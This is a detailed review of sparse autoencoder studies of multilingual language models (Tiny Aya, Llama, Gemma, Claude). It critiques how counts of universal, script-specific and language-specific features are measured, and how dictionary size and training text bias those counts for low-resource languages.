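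This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the tokenizer explanation, but fragmentation could still affect density within a single script. Density could rise with fragmentation among Latin-script languages while the Indic languages, with low density for some other reason, pull the overall correlation down. Calculating the correlation separately for each script would settle this.

Counting features per character instead of per token changes the ranking. Gujarati moves from last place to the middle, with about 74 features per character, compared with about 30 for a typical European language and about 223 for Irish.

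Neither tokens nor characters are a neutral unit for comparing languages. A token can be a whole word in English but a fragment of one in Gujarati, and a Gujarati consonant letter usually includes a vowel, so one character holds more than a Latin letter does. Cohere Labs trusts the gradient among the other 59 languages more than the Irish figure, because Irish is slightly more fragmented than English. But Gujarati's position in that gradient depends on whether density is measured per token or per character, while Irish has a high density either way.

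### Universal, script-specific and language-specific features

Using the fixed shares described in the previous section, Cohere Labs classified 12,504 of the Global SAE's features as universal (about 76%), 975 as script-specific (6%), 226 as language-specific (1.4%) and 2,640 as mixed (16%). They see this as confirming their expectation that a model with balanced training would have mostly shared features. They warn that the exact percentage depends on the loose thresholds, but consider the dominance of shared features reliable.

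The universal features reveal little about low-resource languages, because a feature can count as universal without firing in all of them. Cohere Labs calculate entropy across scripts, which groups Yoruba with English, French and more than 30 other Latin-script languages. A feature that fires in English, Hindi, Arabic, Thai and Chinese but never in Yoruba could still count as universal.

The 76% is also a share of the dictionary, so each feature counts once however often it fires. The first hypothesis, that low-resource languages have fewer shared concept features, is instead about how many of the 218 features active on an average Yoruba token are shared, and how many of those respond to a meaning. The published counts include neither number, although anyone could calculate the first from the released SAEs.

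Cohere Labs used its Command A model to label each feature based on the FLORES sentences where it fired most strongly, and checked a few of the labels by hand. One checked feature fires on German pronouns and particles such as *sie* and *zu*, and another fires on Nepali verb endings. The Nepali feature is more convincing evidence of language-specific knowledge than a feature for Thai script, because the sample also included Hindi and Marathi, which use the same script as Nepali.

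### The base-rate error

Cohere Labs first applied the 60% rule to the raw firing counts and got 941 language-specific features, of which 752 (80%) belonged to Irish. This happened because more features fire on each Irish token than on tokens in other languages. Irish therefore accounts for a large share of the firing even of features that have nothing to do with Irish.

Giving each language the same total number of firings corrects for this. If $p_s^L$ is the activation probability of feature $s$ in language $L$ and $d_L$ is that language's density, the corrected share is

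$$\text{share}_s^L = \frac{p_s^L / d_L}{\sum_I p_s^I / d_I}$$

where the sum runs over all the languages, including $L$.

For example, a feature might fire on 6% of Irish tokens and 1% of tokens in each of four languages as dense as English. Irish's raw share is 6 out of 10, or 60%, so the feature counts as Irish-specific. After the correction, Irish contributes 0.06/645, or about 0.000093, and each of the others contributes 0.01/143, or about 0.000070. Irish's share falls to about 25%, and the feature no longer counts as specific to any language.

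The correction requires a different firing rate in each language. Suppose again that a feature fires on 1% of tokens in each of four languages of English-like density. To reach a 60% share in a fifth language, it would have to fire on 27% of tokens in Irish, 9% in Yoruba or just under 4% in Gujarati. These differences are fair if the extra features in Irish and Yoruba are noise from the loose thresholds. If those features fire because the model has more to represent on each token, the correction removes some genuine Irish and Yoruba features and admits weaker Gujarati ones. The raw figure of 752 is almost certainly too high, but the corrected figure may also be wrong.

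After the correction, 226 language-specific features remained. Irish still had 93 of them (41%), and Irish and Welsh together had 52%. Cohere Labs therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from the count for any single language.

### Languages with at most one feature of their own

Of the 61 languages, 40 have no language-specific feature or only one. The second hypothesis predicts that low-resource languages have more features that only identify the language, and Irish and Welsh seem to fit it. The fine-tuning data helps to show that most other low-resource languages cannot. Salamanca and colleagues gave 23 languages a share of 1.4% or more of that data, and every other language 1.1% or less, so at least 38 of the 61 languages had small shares. Only 21 of the 61 have two or more language-specific features, so at least 17 of those 38 have one or none.

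Fine-tuning share is an imperfect measure of resources, and the true number is probably higher than 17, because some of the 21 are likely to be large languages. Some of the 226 features respond to something narrower than a language, such as Nepali verb endings, so fewer than 226 merely mark a language.

However, the 60% rule makes it hard for any language to have its own features in a sample of 61 languages. Suppose a feature fires on 30% of Yoruba tokens and on 0.5% of tokens in each of the other 60 languages, and that all languages are equally dense. By most standards this is clearly a Yoruba feature, since it fires 60 times as often in Yoruba as in any other language. But the rates in the other languages add up to 30%, so Yoruba's share is only 50%, which is below the threshold. More than half of the languages use the Latin alphabet, so at least three quarters of the feature's firing is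 in Latin script, and it would be counted as a script feature.

Loose thresholds make this kind of faint background firing more common. The low count for most languages could therefore mean that the model has few features for them, or that weak firing in other languages caused their features to be put in other categories. Comparing each feature's rate in its top language with its rate in the second language, as SAE-LAPE does, would avoid the problem because the background firing would not accumulate across languages.

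### The four regional versions

Cohere Labs also wanted to know whether specializing a model for a region creates new features or makes more use of existing ones. The table shows how the features divide in each version.

| Version | Universal | Script-specific | Language-specific | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 12,504 | 975 | 226 | 2,640 |
| Fire | 12,909 | 717 | 233 | 2,504 |
| Earth | 12,631 | 844 | 197 | 2,680 |
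| Water | 12,518 | 832 | 203 | 2,791 |

The four versions are very similar. Global seemed far more differentiated than the others before the density correction, but the correction removed that difference along with most of the Irish features. Fire, the South Asian version, has the fewest script-specific features, although the South Asian languages use seven scripts. Earth has the fewest language-specific features, but its count is not a fair test because the missing African languages are among those it specializes in.

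Cohere Labs takes the similar totals as a sign that specialization redistributes existing features, but calls this a hypothesis. Another reason for caution is that Salamanca and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the base model for each region and then merged it with the globally fine-tuned one, so every regional model contains part of Global. This procedure would likely produce similar totals whatever happened to individual features.

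Comparing the totals across models is also a problem because each SAE learned its own dictionary, so feature 100 in Global has no connection with feature 100 in Earth. Two models could have the same number of language-specific features for different languages. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for two models, so researchers can see which features exist in both. Cohere Labs plan to use one for their follow-up.

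A crosscoder may not settle the question either. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), a preliminary report from Anthropic's interpretability team, found that the features a crosscoder assigns to only one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. Any features a crosscoder found only in Earth could therefore be hard to interpret, and showing that they are related to African languages would take more work.

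### Thai features and the quality of Thai answers

The project began with a reported failure in which Tiny Aya's Thai answers collapsed into Vietnamese. The team could not reproduce it and concluded that the hardware or the decoding settings had probably caused it. They found, however, that Tiny Aya Global often invents facts in fluent Thai. When asked about Ayutthaya, the former royal capital, it described an Indian television actress born in Kolkata. They then tested whether the features that fire on Thai text respond differently when an answer is bad.

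The model wrote 30 answers to open-ended Thai instructions, 29 of which stayed in Thai. Command A graded their quality, with help from LaBSE, a model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages. The correlation between quality and the strength of the Thai features was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.41. The Thai features fired about as strongly on invented answers as on good ones and on the human translations in FLORES. Their activation dropped only in the one answer that did not stay in Thai.

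With 30 answers, the test could have missed a moderate relationship, as Cohere Labs say, but there was little reason to expect one. A feature that fires on almost all Thai text should also fire on a fluent Thai sentence about an imaginary actress. The result supports the view that these features mark the language, or perhaps only its script, since all the Thai answers were in Thai letters. Other SAE features might still respond to errors. Features for places or television, for example, might have behaved differently when the model was asked about Ayutthaya, but the team did not report on them.

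One measure, the entropy of the active features, did detect a failure. Entropy measures how varied the features are, and it fell when the model began repeating itself. Its correlation with the rate of repeated four-token sequences was −0.41. With 30 answers, the confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to −0.06, so the effect is probably real but could be very small. It is also unsurprising, because repetitive text should keep activating the same features.

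The probe covers only Thai, which has 200 times as much public monolingual text as Yoruba. Tiny Aya's translation score is 0.31 for Thai and 0.13 for Yoruba. If a language's identity features fire at full strength even when the model has learned little else about the language, that should be easier to see in Yoruba. For Yoruba, the researchers would also need a better judge than another language model.

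## Feature counts and activation strength in Llama, Gemma and Claude models

Tiny Aya's developers worked to balance its languages, whereas most other models that researchers have examined with SAEs were trained mainly on English. If having little training text reduces the number of features a language shares with others, the effect should be larger in those models. But studies of them rarely include a low-resource language, and the design of the study that comes closest could by itself produce the main result.

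### Language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B

Andrylie and colleagues applied SAE-LAPE, the entropy score with frequency rules, to all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They chose eight languages because Meta officially supports them, and added Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese because the model does reasonably well in them. It scored between 39% and 47% in those four on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would give 33%. They also included Japanese, Korean and Chinese to widen the range of language types. Choosing languages by the model's ability tends to exclude low-resource ones, which is one reason none of the 15 is low-resource.

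SAE-LAPE classified 540 of Llama's roughly 2.1 million features as language-specific and 503 as shared by two or more languages. The rest failed its frequency rules, leaving only about one feature in 2,000 classified. Just over half of the classified features are language-specific, compared with 1.4% of Tiny Aya's dictionary. This difference doesn't show that Llama shares less, because most of Tiny Aya's universal features probably fire too rarely to pass SAE-LAPE's rules, and leaving such features out raises the language-specific share.

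Most of the 540 features are in the middle and late layers. Andrylie and colleagues list the layer of each feature for Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Korean. Of these 121 features, 102 are in the upper half of the model and 57 are in the last three layers. Features shared by two to eight languages are also mostly in the middle and late layers, but those shared by nine to 15 are concentrated in the early and middle layers.

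Andrylie and colleagues take this as support for the view that a model's languages converge in the middle layers and separate near the end. The late features fit this view fairly well. The widely shared ones are weaker evidence, because SAE-LAPE's frequency rules favour features for commas or word endings over features for meanings. Training may also affect the profile, which is why Harrasse and colleagues retrained models on different mixtures of languages.

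Andrylie and colleagues checked which words each language-specific feature makes more likely by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which converts an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A French feature in layer 5 raises the scores of "France", "Antoine" and "Quebec", and one in layer 13 raises those of "le", "la" and "les". Other results make little sense, such as a German feature in layer 15 that raises the scores of "Pokemon", "Taco" and "Elvis". The method captures only a feature's direct effect on the output, so a feature that affects the output through later layers can look meaningless.

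The automatic descriptions of the features are also incomplete. Andrylie and colleagues tested them by asking a language model to predict, from the description alone, whether a feature would fire in a given sentence. The median accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. For Korean, 93% of the sentences that the model predicted would activate a feature did so, but the model missed 57% of the sentences that activated one. The features fire on far more Korean text than their descriptions cover, as language-identity features would.

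### Which languages have the most features of their own

The SAEs were trained mainly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian text. Andrylie and colleagues report that each of these languages has fewer language-specific features than any of the other ten they studied. French has 11, German 13 and Italian 18, compared with 22 for Korean, 24 for Chinese, 26 for Russian and 33 for Japanese.

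English and Spanish must each have fewer than 22 features, so at least 351 of the 540 belong to Portuguese, Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Those six languages average at least 58 features each, about five times the French figure.

This pattern only partly fits the hypothesis that languages with less text have more language-identity features, because Japanese and Portuguese have plenty of text. The languages with few features are also the ones the SAEs saw most in training. The dictionary may have split French into many narrow features that each fire too rarely to pass the 10% rule, while Turkish got a few broad ones that fire on any Turkish text. English shows signs of this splitting, since one of its features in layer 15 responds to conversational fragments and another to formal or factual writing.

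The test sentences also differ between languages. Andrylie and colleagues combined FLORES+ with XNLI and PAWS-X, a set of paraphrase pairs, but these two cover only some of the 15 languages, and neither includes Italian or Portuguese. Each language therefore has between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, and the style varies because XNLI contains transcribed phone calls. Some of the measured difference between languages could come from the type of text.

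### Identifying a language from its features

Andrylie and colleagues also used the features to identify the language of a text. They ran Wikipedia paragraphs from the WiLI-2018 collection through each model, counted how often each language's features fired across all tokens and layers, and chose the language with the highest count. They compared the results with fastText, a standard classifier that works from words and letter sequences.

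In Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE method did slightly worse than fastText, and the same method with individual neurons did poorly. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 2 models. Recall is the share of a language's paragraphs that the classifier found, and precision is the share of paragraphs assigned to a language that were in that language.

| Classifier | Accuracy, 15 languages | English recall | Turkish recall | Turkish precision |
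|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 9.8% | 99.6% | 75.8% |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 0% | 100% | 47.3% |
| fastText | 98.3% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

English accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. On the other 14 languages, the SAE method found about 98% of the paragraphs in both models, the same as fastText. English has the fewest language-specific features of the 15 languages, so it rarely has the highest count. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the shortfall to this bias, which they find is stronger in JumpReLU SAEs, such as Gemma's, than in TopK SAEs.

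They also suggest that the low Turkish scores may reflect Gemma's limited ability in Turkish. This seems unlikely, because the classifier found nearly every Turkish paragraph. It erred by labeling paragraphs in other languages as Turkish, and most of these were almost certainly English.

The number of language-specific features is a bad measure of how well a model knows a language. Gemma knows English best, yet the method cannot recognise English at all in the larger Gemma model. Successful identification is also weak evidence of understanding, since fastText does at least as well using only letter sequences. A low-resource language could be easy to identify even if the model understands almost none of it.

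The Llama classifier mistook one German sentence for Russian. The sentence is about a Russian chess player and gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A Russian-specific feature in layer 6 fired on the Cyrillic letters, as a script feature would. Another in layer 10 fired on the name in both alphabets, so it responds to something about Russian names and not just to the script. Russian also had an advantage in the count because it had 26 features to German's 13.

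### Five languages in Gemma 2 2B

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, in *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* (2025), trained multilingual SAEs on layers 5, 13 and 21 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B. They scored each feature by the entropy of its activation across English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Layer 5 had the most multilingual features, and layer 13 had both multilingual and language-specific ones.

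All five languages had features of their own, which Harrasse and colleagues present as evidence against the view that models' middle layers are centred on English. This counts against a strong version of that view, in which only English has dedicated features. It is less informative about whether the shared features work better in English, because a feature can fire in five languages and still be most useful in one.

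None of the five languages is low-resource. The study's poster asks whether researchers can help low-resource languages without further training, but its example is Arabic, which has a great deal of text online. Many models handle Arabic worse than that amount of text would suggest.

*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* tested Arabic on indirect object identification, in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "Amina and Paul went to the shop, and Paul gave a drink to" with "Amina". Gemma 2 2B started at 50% in Arabic, no better than guessing between the two names. The paper attributes the failure to sparse feature activation and to a tokenizer that breaks Arabic words into fragments.

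Tiny Aya's Indic languages also have fragmented words and few active features, yet Hindi and Gujarati got better translation scores than Yoruba, so sparse activation does not have to cause failure. In Gemma, sparse activation may be a result of the model's failure to process the Arabic sentence, not the cause. Harrasse and colleagues improved the Arabic score by adding a direction taken from another language, such as French. This makes it more likely that something useful was missing, though fragmentation may not be the reason.

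### Overlap between translations in Claude

Anthropic's interpretability team compared the features that fire in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text with those that fire on its translation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's plain-language summary, describes an experiment in which the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Of the 27 features the team grouped as multilingual, 20 fired on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagram of how the model reached its answer for each prompt.

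The team then tested whether this holds for ordinary text. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version. For each paragraph, language pair and layer, they computed the Jaccard similarity of the two feature sets. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features near the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific, and those in the middle were shared more. Its features also overlapped more across languages than a smaller model's did, most noticeably between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet. If that holds for other languages, feature sharing should depend less on script in larger models. But English, French and Chinese are among the best-resourced languages, and the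 summary mentions Tagalog only as a language Claude can speak.

Using Claude's own translations may also raise the overlap. A model's translation is often more literal than a person's, so the French may follow the English closely. A poor Yoruba translation could instead lower the overlap. Comparing French with Yoruba on this measure would require human translations checked by native speakers.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap also rises as the text gets longer. One possible reason is that features unrelated to meaning, such as those that fire weakly by accident or track position in the text, accumulate in both sets. The other is that the model understands a text better after reading more of it, and that this understanding is similar in different languages.

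To test whether the overlap came from accidental firings or from shared understanding that builds up with context, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. Sentence length does not change systematically over a paragraph, so accidental firings should affect both equally. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more, probably because any opening sentence activates features for the start of a text. Both results favour the explanation that shared understanding builds up with context. Anthropic asks readers to treat them as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

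If that is right, FLORES sentences are a harsh test of shared features, because researchers usually present them one at a time. The missing context might also reduce overlap more for a language the model knows poorly, since the model may need several sentences to extract what an English reader would get from one. A paragraph-length test in Yoruba could show whether the overlap rises to the level of French or stays low.

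### Weaker activations in Gemma 2 2B

*Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, by Richmond Sin Jing Xuan, Jalil Huseynov and Yang Zhang of the National University of Singapore, measures how strongly features activate in ten languages. The researchers used Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features and the text that activates them, to find English phrases on which features in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers reached at least 80% of their maximum strength. They cut each phrase to seven tokens around the peak and translated it into nine languages with the Helsinki-NLP translation models, which gave about six million phrases.

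They then measured how strongly the feature fired on each version, averaged over phrases, and compared two groups of languages in each layer $l$:

$$\Delta A_l = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{med-low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}} \times 100$$

Activations were lower for the "medium-to-low resource" languages (Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam) than for the high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian). They were lower by 18.06% at layer 0, 26.27% at layer 6, where the gap was widest, and 19.89% at layer 25.

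Of the languages in these studies, Malayalam and Marathi come closest to being low-resource. Indonesian and Catalan fit that description less well. Gemma scored higher in both than in Russian on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the group labels do not match the model's ability very well.

### English in the high-resource group

A more serious problem is that the high-resource group includes English. The researchers chose every phrase because a feature peaked on it in English, so the English average is bound to be high, which raises the whole group's average.

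If English has a mean activation of 10 and each of the other nine languages has 3.6, the high-resource average is $(10 + 4 \times 3.6)/5 = 4.88$, the other group's average is 3.6, and the gap is 26%. That gap is almost the published maximum, even though features in this example activate as strongly on Malayalam as on Spanish.

The real figures are close to this. Richmond and colleagues divided each language's activation by the English activation for each feature, and the average ratios for the nine languages range from 0.05 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.31. Even the language with the highest ratio was well below English, so much of the difference has nothing to do with scarce text. The ratios vary a lot between languages, with the largest gaps in Malayalam and Marathi, so scarce text may have a real effect in addition to the English effect. The 26.27% figure cannot separate the two. Leaving English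 out of the high-resource group would be an easy first step towards doing so.

### Selection and translation

The effect of selecting phrases in English would remain even if English were removed from the group. Almost any change to a phrase that produces one of a feature's highest activations will lower the activation, and an English paraphrase would probably lower it too. Many features also respond to particular English words or fragments, so they should not fire on a translation, however well the model represents its meaning.

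Gemma's SAEs add to the problem because they were trained mainly on English text, so their features lean towards English. One way to measure the selection bias would be to reverse the procedure and choose phrases on which features peak in Malayalam, then translate them into English. If the features fired more weakly on the English translations than on the Malayalam originals, the selection would explain at least part of the gap.

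Translation errors are likely to affect Malayalam and Marathi more than Spanish. A seven-token window is often an incomplete phrase, which gives a translation system little context. Richmond and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have biased the comparison, particularly for the medium-to-low-resource languages. Even the professional translations in FLORES had serious errors in some low-resource languages, so machine translations of fragments are probably worse.

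Short phrases also lack the context that increased the overlap between languages in Anthropic's experiment. Splitting words into more tokens could be another source of bias. If the researchers averaged a feature's activation over all the tokens in a phrase, the extra tokens in Malayalam would lower the mean, just as they lower an activation probability.

### Why weaker firing is not the same as fewer shared features

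Weaker average firing in low-resource languages, even if measured without bias, could mean that the same features fire less strongly or that fewer features are shared. For example, if four features each fire at a strength of 10 on an English phrase, all four might fire at 7.5 on the Malayalam translation, or three might fire at 10 and the fourth not at all. The average across the four features is 25% lower in both cases, but the Jaccard similarity is 1 in the first case, because the same features are active, and 0.75 in the second.

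If all the features fire more weakly on the Malayalam word, the model may have recognised the meaning with less confidence, or with the same confidence but a smaller activation. If a feature is missing, the model may not have connected the word to the concept at all, or it may have represented the concept in a separate Malayalam direction, which a dictionary trained mostly on English might not contain.

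The language with the lowest ratio has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Since a ratio cannot be negative, most of its features must have fired very weakly or not at all, while a few fired strongly. Missing features therefore probably matter more than weak ones here. It is still unclear whether the model doesn't understand the missing concepts or a bad translation left them out.

Richmond and colleagues found that languages with a larger activation gap from English scored lower on benchmarks, with correlations of −0.95 for ARC-Challenge and MMLU and −0.93 for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage. These correlations are based on about ten languages, and Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam have the lowest scores on all three tests. Anything that sets these three apart, such as their scripts, poorer translations or less training text,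 could also explain the correlations.

### Fine-tuning to raise the activations

Strengthening weak activations is a better test of whether they cause poor performance. Richmond and colleagues did this with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They trained on 4,000 samples with an objective that reduced the difference between the activations for English and for the other language, and penalised changes to the English activations.

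At layer 20, activations rose by 93.87% in Marathi, 87.69% in Malayalam and 86.32% in Hindi, while English activations kept more than 90% of their original strength. Because the training rewarded stronger activations, the rise shows that the method worked but not that the model's comprehension improved.

The gains also differ by script. The four other languages in Latin script gained between 43% and 63%, and the five in other scripts gained between 67% and 94%. Russian and Chinese, both in the high-resource group, gained more than Indonesian and Catalan. The original weakness thus seems to correlate more closely with distance from English, or at least from its alphabet, than with resources.

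The table shows what happened to Malayalam on the benchmarks. All three are multiple-choice tests with four options, so guessing would give about 25%.

| Test | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 2,497 | 26.34% | 27.77% |
| HellaSwag | 6,019 | 29.44% | 27.03% |
| MMLU | 12,414 | 29.05% | 25.10% |

The paper's abstract describes the results as "modest but consistent improvements", but two of the three Malayalam scores fell. The 1.44-point gain on ARC-Challenge could easily be chance, because the standard error with that many questions is about 0.9 points. The losses on HellaSwag and MMLU are larger relative to their standard errors, which are about 0.6 and 0.4 points.

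Richmond and colleagues conclude that aligning activations is not enough on its own. That is fair but rather generous, because activations nearly doubled while the model's MMLU accuracy fell from slightly above chance to no better than chance.

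## How the dictionary's training data and size affect the counts

A feature count covers only the directions that an SAE learned, and the model may use others. For example, Tiny Aya might represent a Yoruba festival along a direction missing from its SAE's dictionary. The SAE would then either leave that direction out of its reconstruction or approximate it with other features, perhaps one for religion and one for Yoruba text in general. Either way, the count would omit this Yoruba-specific concept.

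There is some evidence that SAEs lose information that distinguishes languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* measures how well Llama 3.1 8B distinguishes 21 languages. For each language, it subtracts the mean activation on the other languages' text from the mean on that language's own text. Its separability score is one minus the share of variance that the 21 resulting vectors have in common. At every layer, the score was lower for the features of Llama Scope, an open set of SAEs, than for the model's raw activations. The paper attributes this to the SAEs' design and to training text skewed towards English, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

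Another loss occurred in a much better set of SAEs. In Gemma 3 4B, adding a single direction to a middle layer's activation switches most translations into English. *Language Defaults Before Content* tested how much of that direction the SAE's features captured. At layer 15, the 50 most relevant features captured 48% of its variance, and 100 features captured 54%. No small group of features corresponded to the direction, even though that SAE had 262,000 features and reconstructed the activations well.

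### The training text of the main dictionaries

The training data for both Gemma Scope, Google's set of SAEs for Gemma 2, and the SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B is weighted towards English. The Llama SAEs, from the research group EleutherAI, were trained on the web corpus RedPajama v2. Andrylie and colleagues found Thai and Turkish features in them, so the corpus's filter presumably missed some text outside its five main languages.

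Newer SAE sets are trained on broader text, but their reports give few details about it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs were trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text, but the report does not give each language's share. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven models and describes its text only as in-house pretraining data.

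| SAEs | Training text | Features per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Gemma 2) | Mainly English | 65,000 and 131,000 in the study by Andrylie and colleagues |
| EleutherAI (Llama 3.2 1B) | RedPajama v2, mainly five European languages | 131,000 |
| Cohere Labs (Tiny Aya) | CulturaX, balanced, without six African languages | 16,384 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma 3) | Same distribution as the model's pretraining text | 16,000 to 1 million |
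| Qwen SAEs (Qwen3 and Qwen3.5) | In-house pretraining text | 32,000 to 128,000 |

Training an SAE on the model's own mixture of text doesn't solve the problem for low-resource languages, because an SAE trains on far less text than the model did. Suppose a model trained on ten trillion tokens, of which 0.01% were Yoruba. That is a billion tokens of Yoruba, enough to learn a good deal. An SAE trained on a billion tokens of the same mixture would get only 100,000 tokens of Yoruba.

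Cohere Labs probably overstate the problem when they say that their SAEs cannot represent the six African languages missing from the training text. If Tiny Aya represents "rain" in Zulu along the same direction as in English, the shared feature should fire on the Zulu word even though the SAE's training text had no Zulu. But the SAE will lack features for anything that the model represents only in the missing languages, so a count would make Zulu look as if it relied entirely on shared features.

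### How often a feature occurs in the training text

The number of times a feature could fire during SAE training is easy to estimate. If the training text has $N$ tokens, a language supplies a share $s$ of them, and a concept appears on a share $r$ of tokens, then

$$n_{\text{one language}} = N\,s\,r, \qquad n_{\text{shared}} = N\,r, \qquad n_{\text{identity}} = N\,s$$

The table assumes a billion training tokens and a concept that appears on one token in 10,000. For each language, the first figure is for a feature that responds to the concept only in that language, the second is for one that responds to it in every language, and the third is for an identity feature that fires on all text in that language.

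| Language's share of the text | One-language concept | Shared concept | Language identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 500,000,000 |
| 1.6% (one of 61 equal shares) | 1,640 | 100,000 | 16,400,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |

An SAE is trained to reduce the total squared error over all its text. If every firing removed the same amount of error, a shared feature would reduce the total 10,000 times as much as the one-language feature in the third row. A dictionary too small for every feature should therefore drop features for rare concepts in rare languages first. A rare feature can make up for this with larger activations, because leaving it out then causes a larger error each time it would have fired, but a factor of 10,000 is hard to offset this way.

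If a language makes up 0.01% of the training text, its identity feature is active as often as a feature for a shared concept. A small dictionary could therefore keep an identity feature for Yoruba and a shared feature for rain while missing every concept that the model represents only in Yoruba. The count would then include few Yoruba-specific features, even if the model had thousands.

The direction of the bias depends on how the model represents the concept. If it represents the Yoruba word for "rain" with the shared direction plus a small Yoruba component, the SAE would miss only that component, and the word would look fully shared. If the model uses a separate Yoruba direction, neither a shared feature nor a Yoruba one would fire, and the model would seem to lack the concept.

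Balancing the text equally across 61 languages reduces the shared feature's advantage from 10,000-fold to 61-fold. That is still large for a dictionary like Tiny Aya's, whose 16,384 features would give each language only about 270 if the SAE divided them equally. The dictionary's limited size may partly explain why universal features dominate in Tiny Aya.

A larger dictionary reduces the competition between features, but it doesn't add training examples. A direction that fires only ten times in a billion tokens is probably too rare for an SAE to learn reliably, even if the dictionary has room for it.

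### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect common features to come first. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few directions from one large fixed set, which they call atoms. Number the atoms from the most to the least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active on an input. An SAE with $m$ features has no room for the atoms after the $m$-th, whose combined frequency is

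$$T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

They call this the tail mass. Under certain conditions, they prove that a well-trained SAE recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of atoms. Making the SAE larger shrinks the tail, so the guarantee reaches less common atoms. They call this the recovery principle.

The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of the dictionary size, $m$. With a constant of 1, that would be about 128 atoms for a dictionary of 16,384 features and about 360 for one of 131,072. SAEs recovered far more in the researchers' simulations. The theorem guarantees recovery only of sufficiently common atoms, so it doesn't prove that SAEs miss any particular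 rare one.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, and more common features were more likely to have one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions.

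Applying this to low-resource languages is an inference. An embedding model produces one vector per text, while the SAEs in the multilingual studies work on tokens. The researchers also left their multilingual dataset out of the four subsets they compared. They showed that dictionaries trained on different text agree on common features, but did not test whether this holds when the texts are in different languages.

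The theorem's conditions also fit languages poorly. It requires that any atom can be active without any other, but a Yoruba-only concept never appears without whatever marks the text as Yoruba. Peng and colleagues have a second theorem for hierarchies in which a parent is active whenever one of its children is. The proof covers two children per parent, though they say more are possible. A language with thousands of its own concepts is far from that case. Still, the theory and the simple frequency count agree, and I know of no result on multilingual SAEs that contradicts them.

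### Dictionary size, sparsity and random seed

A larger dictionary can also break a broad feature into narrower ones. In Peng and colleagues' smallest SAE, which had 512 features, one feature for the initial letter "a" fired on 96% of inputs starting with "ab" and 99% of those starting with "as". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the closest equivalent fired on only 24% and 39% of these inputs, because separate features for "ab" and "as" fired instead. The general feature became easier to find again in the largest SAEs. This dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per input as the largest.

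The same kind of splitting may be why Andrylie and colleagues found so few French-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, and the low limit on active features in that model's SAEs would encourage splitting. The Qwen SAEs could be used to check the effect of sparsity, since most of the Qwen models have SAEs of the same size with 50 and with 100 active features. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the wider SAE also has more active features, so comparing their SAEs would not separate the effect of sparsity from that of width.

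Peng and colleagues also found that larger SAEs have about as many broad features as smaller ones, but a longer tail of narrow ones. If that holds for language models, the share of universal features should fall as the dictionary grows, even though their number stays about the same. Tiny Aya's 76% would then depend partly on its dictionary size of 16,384 features. Gemma Scope 2 would allow a good test because it has SAEs with 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features for the same four layers of each model. If Yoruba-specific features kept appearing as the SAEs got larger, the low counts in small dictionaries would be weak evidence about the model.

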